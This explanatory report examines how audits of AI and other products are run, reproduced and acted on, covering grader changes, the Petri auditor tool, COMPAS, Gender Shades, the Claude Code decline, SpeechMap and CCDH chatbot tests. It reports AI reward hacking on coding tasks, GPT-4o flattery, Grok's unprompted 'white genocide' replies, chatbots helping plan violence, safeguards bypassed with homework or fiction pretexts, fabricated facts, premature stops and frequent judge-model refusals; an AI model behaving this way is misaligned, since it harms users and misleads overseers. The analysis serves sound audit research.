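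Kaplan also found that a change in a model can be visible under one setting and not another. He trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that can reason before it answers, on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, it answered the test questions much like a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share increased. Two careful testers could therefore disagree about whether the model had changed. Kaplan changed his models deliberately, and it is not clear that a vendor's routine updates would have the same effect. But Grok 4.20's results on SpeechMap differed by 36 points between its two reasoning settings, which is reason enough for auditors to report which one they used.

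### Changing the grader

When SpeechMap replaced its judge in spring 2026, it regraded all 569,000 saved replies. The questions and answers stayed the same, so any differences in the grades came from the change of judge. About 5% of the individual judgements changed, but the share of replies graded "complete" fell only from 63.76% to 63.62%, because about 11,200 replies lost that grade and 10,400 gained it.

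They did not cancel out for every model. Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini rose by 10.6 points, from 53.7% to 64.3%, while Google's Gemma 3 27B fell by 8.0 points. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 lost almost a quarter of its score, dropping from 27.1% to 20.8%, although it had answered no new questions. The developer suspects that the new judge is more likely to accept messy replies from older and weaker models.

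xAI makes the new judge and is one of the companies SpeechMap ranks, but its own score moved by no more than one point. The models that gained most came from its competitors Microsoft, Mistral and Alibaba.

SpeechMap's comparison of candidate judges is weaker evidence that the new judge is accurate. Before choosing a new one, the team reviewed the old judge's grades where other models broadly disagreed with it, and corrected some of those grades. As the developer acknowledges, this moved the reference grades towards the consensus, so every candidate's score improved. A better check would have people grade a random sample of replies without knowing which company's model wrote them.

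SpeechMap regraded its whole collection, so readers can still compare its current scores with each other, but not safely with scores they wrote down in 2025.

People also disagree about grades. In the study of delusional conversations by Kirgis and colleagues, two human graders' scores for particular behaviours had a correlation of only 0.41, where 1 would mean that the scores rose and fell exactly together. Each grader agreed more with GPT-5 than with the other human. The main findings were the same whichever grader the researchers used. That is more reassuring than high agreement on individual replies would have been.

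### When a model runs the audit

Some auditors now have a model devise the test as well as grade it. In the tool Petri, an auditor model invents a scenario and plays everyone in it except the target, the model under test. Judge models then score how badly the target behaved. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the results depend on what the auditor model reads beforehand. The study ran about 20 audits for each combination of models, behaviour and reading material, and scored them from 1 to 10.

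The clearest effects were on reward hacking, which here meant cheating on coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. With nothing extra for the auditor to read, the average score was 1.7 when GPT-5.6 Sol audited Grok 4.5 and 4.8 when Grok 4.5 audited another copy of itself. The judges were the same in both cases.

The auditor's reading material made as much difference as the choice of auditor. When GPT-5.6 Sol could read records of Grok's performance on a related benchmark, the average score rose from 1.7 to 6.1. The benchmark's abstract, which the researchers had supplied with the records, had nearly the same effect on its own. Real software code, which other researchers had used to make scenarios more realistic, cut the score in Grok's audit of itself from 4.8 to 1.3.

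Neither kind of material consistently affected the other two behaviours, which were obeying harmful instructions and approving a bad code change under pressure. The benchmark records also stopped making a difference when Slater and colleagues switched to another team's description of reward hacking.

It isn't clear which of these scores is right. The code may have distracted the auditor model from finding a real weakness, or it may have made the scenario realistic enough that the target behaved as it would in real use. Petri was originally built to find bad behaviour, and one damning transcript is enough for that. But a tester who uses it to rank vendors needs to use the same auditor model, prompts, reading material and judges throughout.

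Vendors can make an audit difficult to repeat. OpenAI's safeguards blocked GPT-5.6 Sol from carrying out some of the audits, and the researchers had to replace Claude Sonnet 5 as a judge because it refused so often.

### Changing the wording

Chen and colleagues also asked their prime-number questions without the instruction to think step by step. Without it, GPT-4's accuracy fell by 8.6 points between March and June 2023, from 59.6% to 51.0%, compared with a fall of 32.9 points with it. The numbers tested and the model snapshots were the same, so the instruction made the decline look almost four times as large.

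Tests of political bias are more vulnerable to this because they have no correct answer to check against. In slides for a talk, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) ask whether testers are measuring something in the model or an artefact of the prompt, then discuss claims that ChatGPT has a liberal bias.

Auditors can get different results from the same chatbot depending on how they treat neutral replies. Suppose a chatbot declines to take sides on 40 of 50 political statements, and gives 8 left-leaning and 2 right-leaning answers to the rest. An auditor who counts only those 10 answers will report that 80% lean left. One who counts all 50 replies will report 16% left, 4% right and 80% neutral. A third who forces the chatbot to choose a side every time will get 50 answers, including 40 that it would not normally give to users.

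When a model refuses a question, TrackingAI uses an earlier answer instead, which is close to banning neutral replies. This rule could also hide a change that matters to users. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 became less willing to answer opinion surveys between March and June 2023, and a score based only on its answers would not have shown this.

Asking each question in several ways reduces the influence of any one wording. Kaplan used six versions of most questions. He treated the six as one question when calculating the margin of error, because a model tends to answer them similarly. Counting them as six separate questions would make the margin too small.

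### Same data, opposite verdicts

Two analysts can accept the same figures and still disagree about what an audit found. This happened with ProPublica's 2016 investigation of COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. In its reply to criticism, ProPublica says that about 60% of the defendants whom COMPAS rated higher risk went on to reoffend, whether they were Black or white. But Black defendants were twice as likely as white ones to get a higher-risk rating and then not reoffend.

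Northpointe, the maker of COMPAS, analysed the same data, and its *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias. The company argued that the program was fair because a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both races.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that a program normally can't satisfy both sides when one group reoffends more than the other. The proof uses four quantities, each calculated separately for each group:

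- p, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of those rated high risk who reoffend.
- FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the program rates high risk.
- FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the program rates low risk.

They are related by the identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

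Suppose the program rates two groups of 1,000 defendants. In both groups, it rates 65% of reoffenders high risk (an FNR of 0.35), and 60% of the defendants it rates high risk reoffend (a PPV of 0.6).

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Reoffenders | 500 | 400 |
| Reoffenders rated high risk | 325 | 260 |
| Non-reoffenders | 500 | 600 |
| Non-reoffenders rated high risk | 217 | 173 |
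| False-positive rate | 43% | 29% |

People rated high-risk reoffend at the same rate in both groups, as Northpointe wanted. But people who will not reoffend are much more likely to be rated high-risk if they are in group A, which was ProPublica's complaint. To lower group A's false-positive rate to 29% without changing the reoffending rate among people rated high-risk, the program would have to miss 57% of that group's reoffenders instead of 35%.

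In the COMPAS data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones. Chouldechova found that the error rates remained unequal at a higher threshold for "high risk" than ProPublica's, which some critics had called too low. More data would not settle whether Northpointe's measure or ProPublica's should count. A judge can use Northpointe's to decide how far to trust a rating. ProPublica's matters more to a defendant, especially if courts punish people rated high risk more harshly. Chouldechova showed how unequal error rates then lead to unequal penalties.

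Reanalysis uncovered mistakes. Northpointe noticed overlapping time periods in part of the data. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* admits the error, which affected 4 of 10,985 defendants, and says removing those defendants would not change the result.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a larger mistake in how ProPublica had assembled its dataset. The overall two-year reoffending rate should have been 36.2%, not 45.1%. The mistake hardly affected the false-positive rates on which ProPublica had based its charge of bias, but it did change the positive predictive values, which both sides had accepted. Chouldechova used the same dataset, so her base rates are probably too high as well, though her proof requires only that they differ between groups.

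### What auditors publish

Outsiders could find the problems with the COMPAS and ChatGPT studies because the original testers had published their data. AI auditors vary in how much they publish.

| Audit | Questions | Dates and versions | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Watchman | All, with the article revisions | Date and model name for each reply | All, on a public website |
| SpeechMap | All | Model names, often with version numbers | All, with old and new gradings |
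| Chen and colleagues | All | Two dated snapshots | All |
| Slater and colleagues | Full prompts for the auditor model | Model names and reasoning settings | Public dataset |
| Kirgis and colleagues | All 14 conversation starters | Months, model names, and app or API | Excerpts in the paper |
| Which? | Examples | Month of the test | A selection |

Even with complete records, nobody can repeat a test once the vendor has retired the model. Access to the model may not be enough either. Anthropic at first failed to reproduce the problems users reported with Claude. Kaplan avoided part of the problem by testing models with public weights, since anyone who keeps a copy can test the same version years later.

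### Withdrawing a result

Consumer Reports made a serious mistake on 4 January 2007, when it reported that 10 of 12 infant car seats gave poor protection in crashes. It had meant to simulate a car being hit from the side at 38 miles an hour. *Consumer Reports vows to do better* (Fitzgerald, 2007) explains that the struck car in such a crash moves off at about half that speed. The outside laboratory that ran the test had the seats move off at the full 38, as they would if the car were hit at around 70. Repeating the procedure would have given the same result, because the error was in the design.

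Consumer Reports withdrew the article on 18 January, two days after the US road safety regulator began supplying evidence about the speed. It wrote to nearly six million subscribers to apologise, according to its press release, published in The Auto Channel's *Consumer Reports Strengthens its Policies* (2007). It then hired two independent experts to find out what had gone wrong.

They partly blamed Consumer Reports' independence. The organisation had a long-standing policy of limiting contact with government and industry, so it designed an unfamiliar test without enough expert advice. It promised to consult outsiders on major new tests, disclose when it used another laboratory and examine surprising results more closely. Its president told Fitzgerald that it would still not share final test methods or results in advance. Volunteer auditors could do the same, asking experts to criticise a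 draft method without giving vendors the questions.

When it tested the seats again seven months later, all of them passed, according to Baby Bargains' *Car seat crash tests. Take two*. By then many parents had read the original story. A safety campaigner told CBS News that undoing the damage would take a "substantial educational effort".

Simonsohn (2011), in *Lessons from an "Oops" at Consumer Reports*, examined whether buyers kept believing the faulty ratings. He collected 5,471 online auctions of car seats from before, during and after the two weeks in which the ratings stood. According to Knowledge at Wharton, he followed six models that Consumer Reports had also rated in 2005. A seat's average price rose or fell by about 3 percentage points for each place it rose or fell in the ranking.

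The mistake had effectively shuffled the ratings at random, so the price changes are good evidence that the ratings themselves influenced buyers. Price changes after a sound test would have been harder to interpret, since buyers might already have known which seats were better.

After the withdrawal, prices returned almost immediately to their old levels, except for the price of an Evenflo seat that had also failed a separate test at the standard speed of 30 miles an hour. The withdrawal had not covered that result, and buyers had apparently noticed. Consumer Reports later dropped its "Not Acceptable" rating for one seat, apparently the same one, after regulators disputed how it had applied the government standard.

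Simonsohn accepts that conditions for a correction were unusually good, because parents care a great deal about safety and Consumer Reports gave them a compelling reason to ignore the ratings. The withdrawal also got more press than the original article, with 118 newspaper stories compared with 51. Chen and colleagues corrected their test of GPT-4 in a revised paper with the same title, and a reader who had seen only the first headlines could easily miss the correction.

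## What AI companies changed after an audit

Companies update their AI products constantly, so some products will improve soon after an audit by coincidence. Evidence that an audit caused a change can come from the timing, the company's stated reason, a retest, or a comparison with companies the audit did not name.

### Telling an effect from a coincidence

If a company made a repair before it heard about the audit, the audit did not cause it. A later repair is weaker evidence that the audit was the cause, because the company may already have been planning it for months. The relevant date is when the company learned of the result, which can be well before publication.

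A company's own explanation for a change is useful if it names the audit. But companies like to look responsive, and they lose nothing by thanking outsiders. An explanation is more convincing when it includes an embarrassing admission, such as that the company's own tests missed the fault.

A retest shows whether the product changed, but not why. If the auditor reuses the old questions, the retest also can't show whether the problem was fixed or the product only improved on those questions.

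Comparing named companies with unnamed ones helps to rule out a general improvement across the industry. If the auditor tested both groups before and after, a simple estimate is:

effect of the audit = improvement at named companies − improvement at unnamed companies

If the error rate falls by 20 percentage points at the companies an audit named and by 15 points at the others, the audit's estimated effect is 5 points, assuming both groups would have improved equally without the audit. The estimate is too low if the publicity also led the unnamed companies to fix their products.

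### Gender Shades and the companies it left out

Gender Shades came closest to this design. In May 2017 it tested how accurately face-analysis products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells Face++, labelled photographs of members of parliament as male or female. The products misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men and up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

The researchers sent the companies an anonymised version of the paper on 19 December 2017 and named them publicly in February 2018. IBM released a new version 66 days after the December notice, Microsoft after 189 days and Megvii after 190. A follow-up study, published in 2019, repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that Gender Shades had not named, Amazon and the much smaller Kairos. The table shows the gap in error rates between the groups each product handled worst and best.

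| Company | Named in Gender Shades | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 points |

Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so we can't calculate how much they improved. At the named companies, the gap shrank by 22 points on average. Amazon's product made no mistakes on lighter-skinned men in 2018, so its gap equalled its error rate for darker-skinned women. If that rate had also fallen by 22 points, it would have been about 54% in 2017, which is worse than random guessing. The same calculation gives about 45% for Kairos, barely better than guessing. General progress in the industry is therefore unlikely to explain all of the named companies' improvement.

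The comparison group had only two companies, and one of them, Kairos, already knew about Gender Shades. Its founder had responded publicly to the study, which was one reason the researchers chose the company.

The companies' explanations also support the audit. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned Gender Shades when they announced their updates. The researchers had not given the photographs to any company before the retest, so the companies could not have trained on them. However, IBM built its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while the retest found 16.97%. IBM had counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99%. Amazon's objection to the ACLU's test also concerned a 99% threshold.

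### Narrow repairs and later withdrawals

*Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested three companies' products in October 2019 on 1,600 photographs of 80 celebrities. Gender Shades had named Microsoft and its follow-up had named Amazon, but nobody had publicly audited the third company, Clarifai. Microsoft's product gave the wrong gender for one photograph and Amazon's for four. Clarifai's accuracy differed by 19.1 percentage points between lighter-skinned men and darker-skinned women.

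Amazon's gap fell from 31.4 points, before any audit of this kind had named the company, to half a point nine months after the follow-up came out. The later test used different photographs, of celebrities, whose faces are probably easier for the software because so many pictures of them are available for training. But the choice of photographs is unlikely to explain such a large fall.

The products also estimated people's ages, which the earlier audits had not tested. On this task, the gaps between the best and worst groups were 29.5 points for Microsoft and 29.1 for Amazon, and darker-skinned women again fared worst. Raji and colleagues suggest that companies may fix only the tasks that outsiders audit.

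That is plausible, but the age results are weak evidence for it. There is no earlier measurement, so the gaps might have been larger before. Age is also much harder to judge than gender. Microsoft's product got within eight years of the right age only 74% of the time, which leaves far more room for a gap. Clarifai, which had felt no pressure from auditors, had a smaller age gap than either of the others.

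The evidence that the wider problem remained is stronger. In 2019 the US standards institute NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones.

IBM and Microsoft later withdrew the gender classifiers they had improved. IBM told Congress in June 2020 that it no longer offered general-purpose face recognition or analysis software, and that it opposed mass surveillance and racial profiling (Axios' *IBM is exiting the face recognition business* (2020)). Microsoft closed gender classification to new customers in June 2022 and gave existing ones a year to stop using it. Microsoft said that software that guesses attributes such as gender could expose people to stereotyping, discrimination or unfair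 denial of services, but it did not mention Gender Shades in its announcement.

Raji and colleagues had already questioned whether this product was worth fixing. They argued that labelling people male or female by their faces can harm transgender and non-binary people even when the software is accurate by its own standard. An audit that measures only accuracy can encourage a vendor to improve a product when withdrawing it would be better.

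Amazon, by contrast, disputed the result of the ACLU's 2018 test and kept selling face recognition to the police for two more years. In June 2020, days after IBM's letter, it announced a one-year pause. Fortune (2020) reports that civil rights groups and some of Amazon's investors had been urging it to stop. The Associated Press adds that Amazon workers had too, and that the murder of George Floyd had renewed attention to racial injustice. The ACLU's test gave these critics a memorable example, but after two years and so much other pressure, nobody can say how much it contributed to the pause.

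Amazon extended the pause in 2021 without explaining why. When the FBI later confirmed it was using the software, Amazon said the pause had only ever covered police forces conducting criminal investigations (Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium*). The company corrected a technical error within about a year of the follow-up test, but was slower and more reluctant to give up customers.

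### xAI asks for a retest

xAI's models typically fulfilled over 90% of SpeechMap's contentious writing requests, but Grok 4 Fast fulfilled only about 78% when SpeechMap tested it in 2025. According to SpeechMap, someone from xAI got in touch a little while after it published the results and asked for a retest, because xAI had changed the system prompt it added to the model to reduce refusals. In the retest, the reasoning version fulfilled 94.1% of the requests, up from 77.5%, and the non-reasoning version fulfilled 97.9%, up from 77.9%.

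Chance can't explain this, because with about 2,100 requests per model, the usual margin of error around a score of 78% is less than two points. For the non-reasoning version, the change cut unfulfilled requests from roughly 460 to 40.

There is good reason to credit SpeechMap, though the evidence comes from SpeechMap's own account. xAI asked SpeechMap to repeat the test, so it had plainly read the first result. We don't know whether xAI had already noticed the refusals, or whether its customers were also complaining about them. xAI also had little reason to resist, because it already wanted what SpeechMap was asking for, and the audit showed that it had missed its own target.

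It is harder to tell whether xAI repaired the model or fitted it to the test. xAI changed a general instruction that also reached ordinary customers, which suggests a repair, and a few lines of instructions could not easily encode answers to 2,100 requests. But all those requests are public, so xAI could have tried different wordings until the score rose. The retest used the same requests, so it can't show which happened. Auditors could find out by sending new requests on the same subjects with both the old and the new system prompt.

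xAI's repair, whatever it was, did not fully carry over to a later model. Grok 4.20 still did very well with reasoning on, but with reasoning off it scored 62.6%, lower than Grok 4 Fast before the repair. SpeechMap's change of judge can't explain the lower score, since it changed no model's score by more than 11 points. SpeechMap suggests that xAI may have tuned the model only in reasoning mode. That would be an oversight, not a change of policy, and of a kind that keeps recurring when a company repairs a system prompt and then trains a new model.

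### What one team's logs showed about Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, reads and edits a project's files and runs commands, often for half an hour without supervision. In spring 2026 many users complained that it had become careless. Most offered anecdotes, but one widely shared analysis on GitHub covered 6,852 saved sessions. LeadDev attributes it to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. A developer posted the same analysis under the title *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), with a note that Claude had produced it from the developer's own data.

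The audit examined records of real work between 30 January and 1 April rather than running a planned test, so the tasks were not held constant. Claude read 6.6 files per edit up to 12 February, but only 2.0 after 8 March. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%, and users interrupted it far more often.

According to the analysis, the cause was a fall in how much Claude reasoned before acting. Anthropic had begun hiding this reasoning from saved sessions in early March, and the complaints grew over the same days. The analysis estimated the length of the hidden reasoning from the length of a coded signature attached to each block of reasoning. Where both were visible, the two lengths had a correlation of 0.97.

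Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on the forum Hacker News as bcherny. He said that hiding the reasoning changed only what users saw, not how much Claude reasoned. The analysis's estimates support his claim. The typical block of reasoning was about 560 characters in the first days of March, when nearly all of it was still visible, and about 600 after Anthropic had hidden all of it. The big drop, from 2,200 characters to 720, had come in February.

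Cherny accepted that two other changes could have reduced reasoning. On 9 February Anthropic had let its new model, Opus 4.6, set the length of its own reasoning. In early March it had lowered the default "effort" setting from high to medium. Only the February change came early enough to explain the February drop.

Some of the other evidence in the analysis is poor. It reports that a script for catching Claude's excuses and premature stops went off 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March and never before. But the developer built the script in response to those incidents, so the earlier zero means very little. The developer's workload had also grown, from between one and three sessions at a time in February to five to ten or more by early March, spread across ten projects. You would expect more interruptions from someone supervising that many agents, even if each one worked as well as before.

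### What Anthropic confirmed

On 23 April the company published Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced the complaints to three changes:

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Claude seemed less intelligent |
| Bug in clearing old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March | 10 April | Claude kept forgetting why it had done things |
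| Instruction to keep replies short | 16 April | 20 April | Worse code; a 3% drop on one internal test |

Anthropic admitted that it had not at first reproduced the problems, either in its staff's own use of Claude Code or in its tests. The bug had passed human and automated code review, and an unrelated change to the display had hidden it in most sessions on staff computers. Weeks of testing had also found nothing wrong with the instruction about short replies. Anthropic found the 3% drop only after it ran a broader set of tests during the investigation.

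The company said that people who sent feedback through the product, or who posted "specific, reproducible examples online", had ultimately enabled it to find and fix the faults. Because this is embarrassing for an AI company to admit, it is good evidence that users' reports mattered. The postmortem does not mention Laurenzo's analysis, so it is not evidence that her analysis in particular mattered. Cherny replied to her shortly before the company restored high effort for everyone, but he proposed only to test it for business customers. Her analysis may have helped to change Anthropic's mind, but so may all the other complaints.

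InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* says the symptoms in the analysis "align closely" with the three causes, but notes that Anthropic did not verify every claim. The dates fit less well. Claude's ratio of reads to edits fell from 6.3 in the first week of February to 1.6 at the end of March, and about two-thirds of that fall came before 4 March, and so before any of the three changes.

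The decision to let the model choose how long to think fits those dates better, and the postmortem leaves it out. After a user sent him five transcripts in a separate exchange, bcherny wrote that the data suggested this feature was giving some turns too little reasoning. Claude had invented facts on turns with no reasoning and had been right on turns with long reasoning. Five transcripts are too few to show how common this was, but they support the analysis's broader claim that too little reasoning was doing harm.

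Anthropic's motive also remains in dispute. Users suspected that it was saving computing power. The company told Axios that the effort change had nothing to do with a shortage (*Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users*), and wrote in its postmortem that it wanted to stop long waits that made the program look frozen. Cherny had mentioned cost as well as speed. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also acknowledged that demand had stretched its infrastructure. This is all consistent with an honest wish to make the product faster, but outsiders cannot check.

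Outside measurements don't help much. Nolan reports that one security company's chief executive claimed a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. Another firm, Veracode, found security flaws in 52% of the tasks it gave to Opus 4.7, about the same as the 51% for the older Opus 4.1. Someone on Reddit reported that the instruction about short replies was still there after Anthropic said it had removed it. Repeating the session analysis on work done after 20 April would have been more useful.

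An audit like SpeechMap's would have missed all three faults, because they affected Claude Code and related products but not the API. Only people using those products could have noticed them. The postmortem came 50 days after the first change. Nolan writes that Anthropic's early communications implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame.

### Two quick reversals in 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update soon after users complained about its flattery. The company later said that the results of its standard tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good. Some of its expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update anyway.

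Many users supplied screenshots of the flattery, but they did not measure how often it happened. They didn't need to, because anyone at OpenAI could see it by opening ChatGPT. A fault this obvious doesn't require an audit, though one would probably be needed to find something subtler, such as a model that flatters only people who seem distressed.

The following month, xAI's Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts on X about unrelated subjects. Users again noticed the problem and shared the replies, which were public and therefore hard to deny. The company again supplied the explanation, blaming an unauthorised change to the system prompt, and promised to publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub.

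Unlike most responses to complaints, publishing prompts makes later audits easier. An auditor who sees a score jump can check whether the instructions changed on the same date. But outsiders still have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use, and they cannot learn from it whether the model's training changed.

### "We have already fixed it"

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) and CNN tested ten chatbots in November and December 2025 to see whether they would help plan violence. The researchers posed as 13-year-old boys and worked through 18 scenarios, including school shootings and synagogue bombings, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Eight chatbots helped in more than half of their responses (LexisNexis' *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*). Claude and Snapchat's My AI mostly refused, and only Claude reliably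 tried to discourage the supposed attacker.

By the time CCDH and CNN published their investigation in March 2026, several companies said they had made changes. The Verge Today's *Ai chatbots investigation help teens plan violence* reports that Meta said it had introduced a fix but did not describe it. Microsoft's Copilot had new safety features, and Google and OpenAI had introduced new models.

These statements may all be true, but none of them shows that the chatbots had stopped helping. A new model is not necessarily safer. The delay of three or four months between test and publication also lets a vendor dismiss the finding as out of date without disputing any of the replies. Google and OpenAI release new models every few months anyway, so their launches are not evidence that the audit had an effect. Meta's fix is more likely to have resulted from the audit, if the company made it after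 hearing from CNN, but "a fix" could mean anything from retraining the model to blocking a few phrases.

Auditors can best answer this kind of reply by rerunning the test in the week of publication. Repeating all 18 scenarios once for each of the four vendors that claimed improvements would take 72 conversations. Gizmodo considered the original study limited in scope and statistical rigour, and a rerun of this size would not fix that, but it would be enough to show whether a chatbot that had usually helped was now usually refusing.

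CCDH says it has made one such check. Its chief executive, Imran Ahmed, told the New York City Council in October 2026 that a new model OpenAI claimed was safer had done worse in CCDH's tests. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises the statement, which gives no figures and ends with an appeal for donations. The statement is a reason to distrust untested assurances, but it is too vague to show how much worse the model was.

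### Testing a promised improvement

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that advises families on technology, tested ChatGPT before and after the launch, using more than 4,000 prompts. This is a good way to check a vendor's promise because the auditor can compare the new results with its own earlier ones. The researchers concluded in October that the product still posed an "unacceptable risk" to young users (TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new teen safety features have been branded an 'unacceptable risk'*). Among other failures, it did not alert parents during some serious conversations about mental health.

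CCDH, which has since renamed itself the Center for Countering Digital Harm, ran a smaller test from 13 to 16 October. *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the researchers set up four accounts for imaginary 13-year-olds in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and Ireland, each linked to a parent's account. They asked every account the same 30 questions about eating disorders, drugs, and suicide and self-harm, and judged 49 of the 120 answers (41%) harmful.

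They then spent up to 20 more minutes on each of the 71 safe answers, often claiming that the question was for homework or fiction. By the end, 98 of the 120 tests (82%) had produced something harmful. The first-answer figure of 41% reflects what a child might get by asking once about these deliberately hard subjects, while the 82% reflects how often the safeguards failed against someone trying to get round them. Neither figure measures how often ordinary teenagers get bad answers.

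OpenAI replied that it was reviewing CCDH's findings, and argued that the method is not applied consistently across AI products. That objection does not affect whether ChatGPT gave those 49 answers to accounts that OpenAI believed belonged to children, though it would be a fair objection to a ranking of chatbots.

The two tests gave different results on the alerts. Common Sense Media's researchers found that only older accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations triggered them, and that a newly linked account could discuss suicide for up to an hour without triggering one. Brinsa reports that in CCDH's test about a month later, OpenAI alerted the British and Irish parents but not the American and Canadian ones. The alerts came within 15 minutes of the researchers first raising suicide or self-harm, though the accounts may have been only a day old.

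OpenAI may have improved the system between the two tests, or the system may work differently in different countries. Human reviewers decide whether to contact a parent, so the result could also depend on who was on duty. Four accounts are too few to distinguish these explanations, so an auditor could easily mistake ordinary variation for a repair or miss a real repair. Opening ten accounts in each country and repeating the same conversations every month would give a much clearer answer.

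### When nothing changes

In response to the CCDH and CNN test, Character.AI said that it displays prominent disclaimers and that conversations with its characters are fictional. Other companies said that they regularly evaluate their safety measures, and none of these replies included a promise to change anything.

SpeechMap's record with Anthropic also makes its success with xAI less impressive. Anthropic ranked eighteenth when SpeechMap introduced its company index and twentieth in spring 2026, though the change of judge accounted for one of the two lost places. SpeechMap's developer had publicly hoped for improvement. Anthropic may never have noticed the ranking, or it may have disagreed with it, since a company that wants its model to decline some contentious requests won't regard a low score as a fault. Gender Shades did not face such disagreement, because nobody at IBM or Microsoft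 would have defended mistaking women for men.

An audit that seems to have changed nothing may still have led the company to make changes it didn't announce. Without a retest, outsiders can't tell whether the company did this or ignored the audit, or whether a fix it claims to have made is real.

| Finding | Company's response | Delay | Outside retest | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face-analysis products misjudged darker-skinned women (Gender Shades) | IBM, Microsoft and Megvii released better versions | 66 to 190 days after notice | Yes, with unnamed companies for comparison | IBM left the market in 2020; Microsoft retired gender labels in 2022–23 |
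| Amazon's software matched 28 members of Congress to mugshots (ACLU) | Amazon disputed it, then paused police sales | About two years | None known | Extended in 2021, but the FBI used the software |
| Grok 4 Fast refused more than earlier models (SpeechMap) | xAI changed the system prompt | Apparently short | Yes, with the same requests | A later model scored 62.6% with reasoning off |
| Claude Code became careless (users, Laurenzo) | Anthropic reversed two changes and fixed a bug | 4 to 34 days after each change | None known | Unclear; one user disputed a reversal |
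| GPT-4o flattered users (users) | OpenAI withdrew the update | Days | Not needed to see the withdrawal | The withdrawn update did not return |
| Grok raised "white genocide" unprompted (users) | xAI promised to publish its prompts | Days | Not applicable | Depends on xAI keeping them current |
| Eight of ten chatbots helped plan violence (CCDH and CNN) | Four vendors claimed improvements | Three to four months, by publication | None known | Unknown |
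| ChatGPT gave harmful answers to teenagers' accounts (CCDH) | OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings | Not applicable | None known | No change to assess |

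## What consumer testers and journalists changed, and how

A tester can't order a company to change a product, but a bad result can drive customers away, bring in a regulator or give someone evidence for a lawsuit. Consumer testers and journalists have changed products in all three ways. The changes took between nine days and six years.

### Nine days to better brakes

On 21 May 2018 Consumer Reports said it could not recommend the Tesla Model 3. It disliked the touchscreen controls and the stiff ride, but the most serious problem was the brakes. The car took 152 feet to stop from 60 miles an hour, about seven feet more than a Ford F-150 pickup. Tesla replied that the car had averaged 133 feet in its own tests.

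Both figures could be right. The first stop in Consumer Reports' test took about 130 feet, but later stops were longer, even after the testers let the brakes cool overnight. They borrowed a second Model 3 from its owner and got similarly long stops, so a defect in the first car was unlikely to be the cause.

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote on Twitter that a software update would probably fix the problem. Tesla sent the update to customers' cars within days. Consumer Reports then measured a stopping distance of 133 feet, and on 30 May it recommended the car.

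The test almost certainly caused the repair. Musk was publicly answering Consumer Reports, and the update corrected the fault its testers had measured. It is much less clear that Tesla was worried about sales. It had hundreds of thousands of reservations for the Model 3 and could not build the cars fast enough. A bad rating might have led some people to cancel, but Musk may also have been embarrassed or have wanted the car to brake properly.

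The repair was quick because it needed only a software update. In February 2019 Consumer Reports withdrew its recommendation of the Model 3 again, this time because owners had reported problems such as loose trim and defective glass. It restored the recommendation in November.

Tesla can update cars remotely, which makes it more like an AI vendor than most manufacturers are. Such a company could also send better software to the tester's car alone, so testers have good reason to borrow another customer's car for the retest.

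### Do ratings change what people buy?

The best evidence that ratings affect sales comes from cases where the rating changed and the product did not, as with the mistaken child-seat ratings of 2007. Hilger, Rafert and Villas-Boas (2011) created such a case by displaying expert scores for randomly chosen wines in a shop. Sales of the low-scoring wines fell, and sales of wines with average or better scores rose.

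It is harder to show that ratings make products better. Jin and Leslie (2003) found that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20% after Los Angeles County began grading restaurants' hygiene in 1998. This became a standard example of the benefits of published ratings. But Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) found the same apparent effect in Southern Californian counties that had not changed their grading. The region had suffered a large salmonella outbreak shortly before the grades came in, so admissions would have fallen anyway.

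### Six years to change Facebook's housing advertisements

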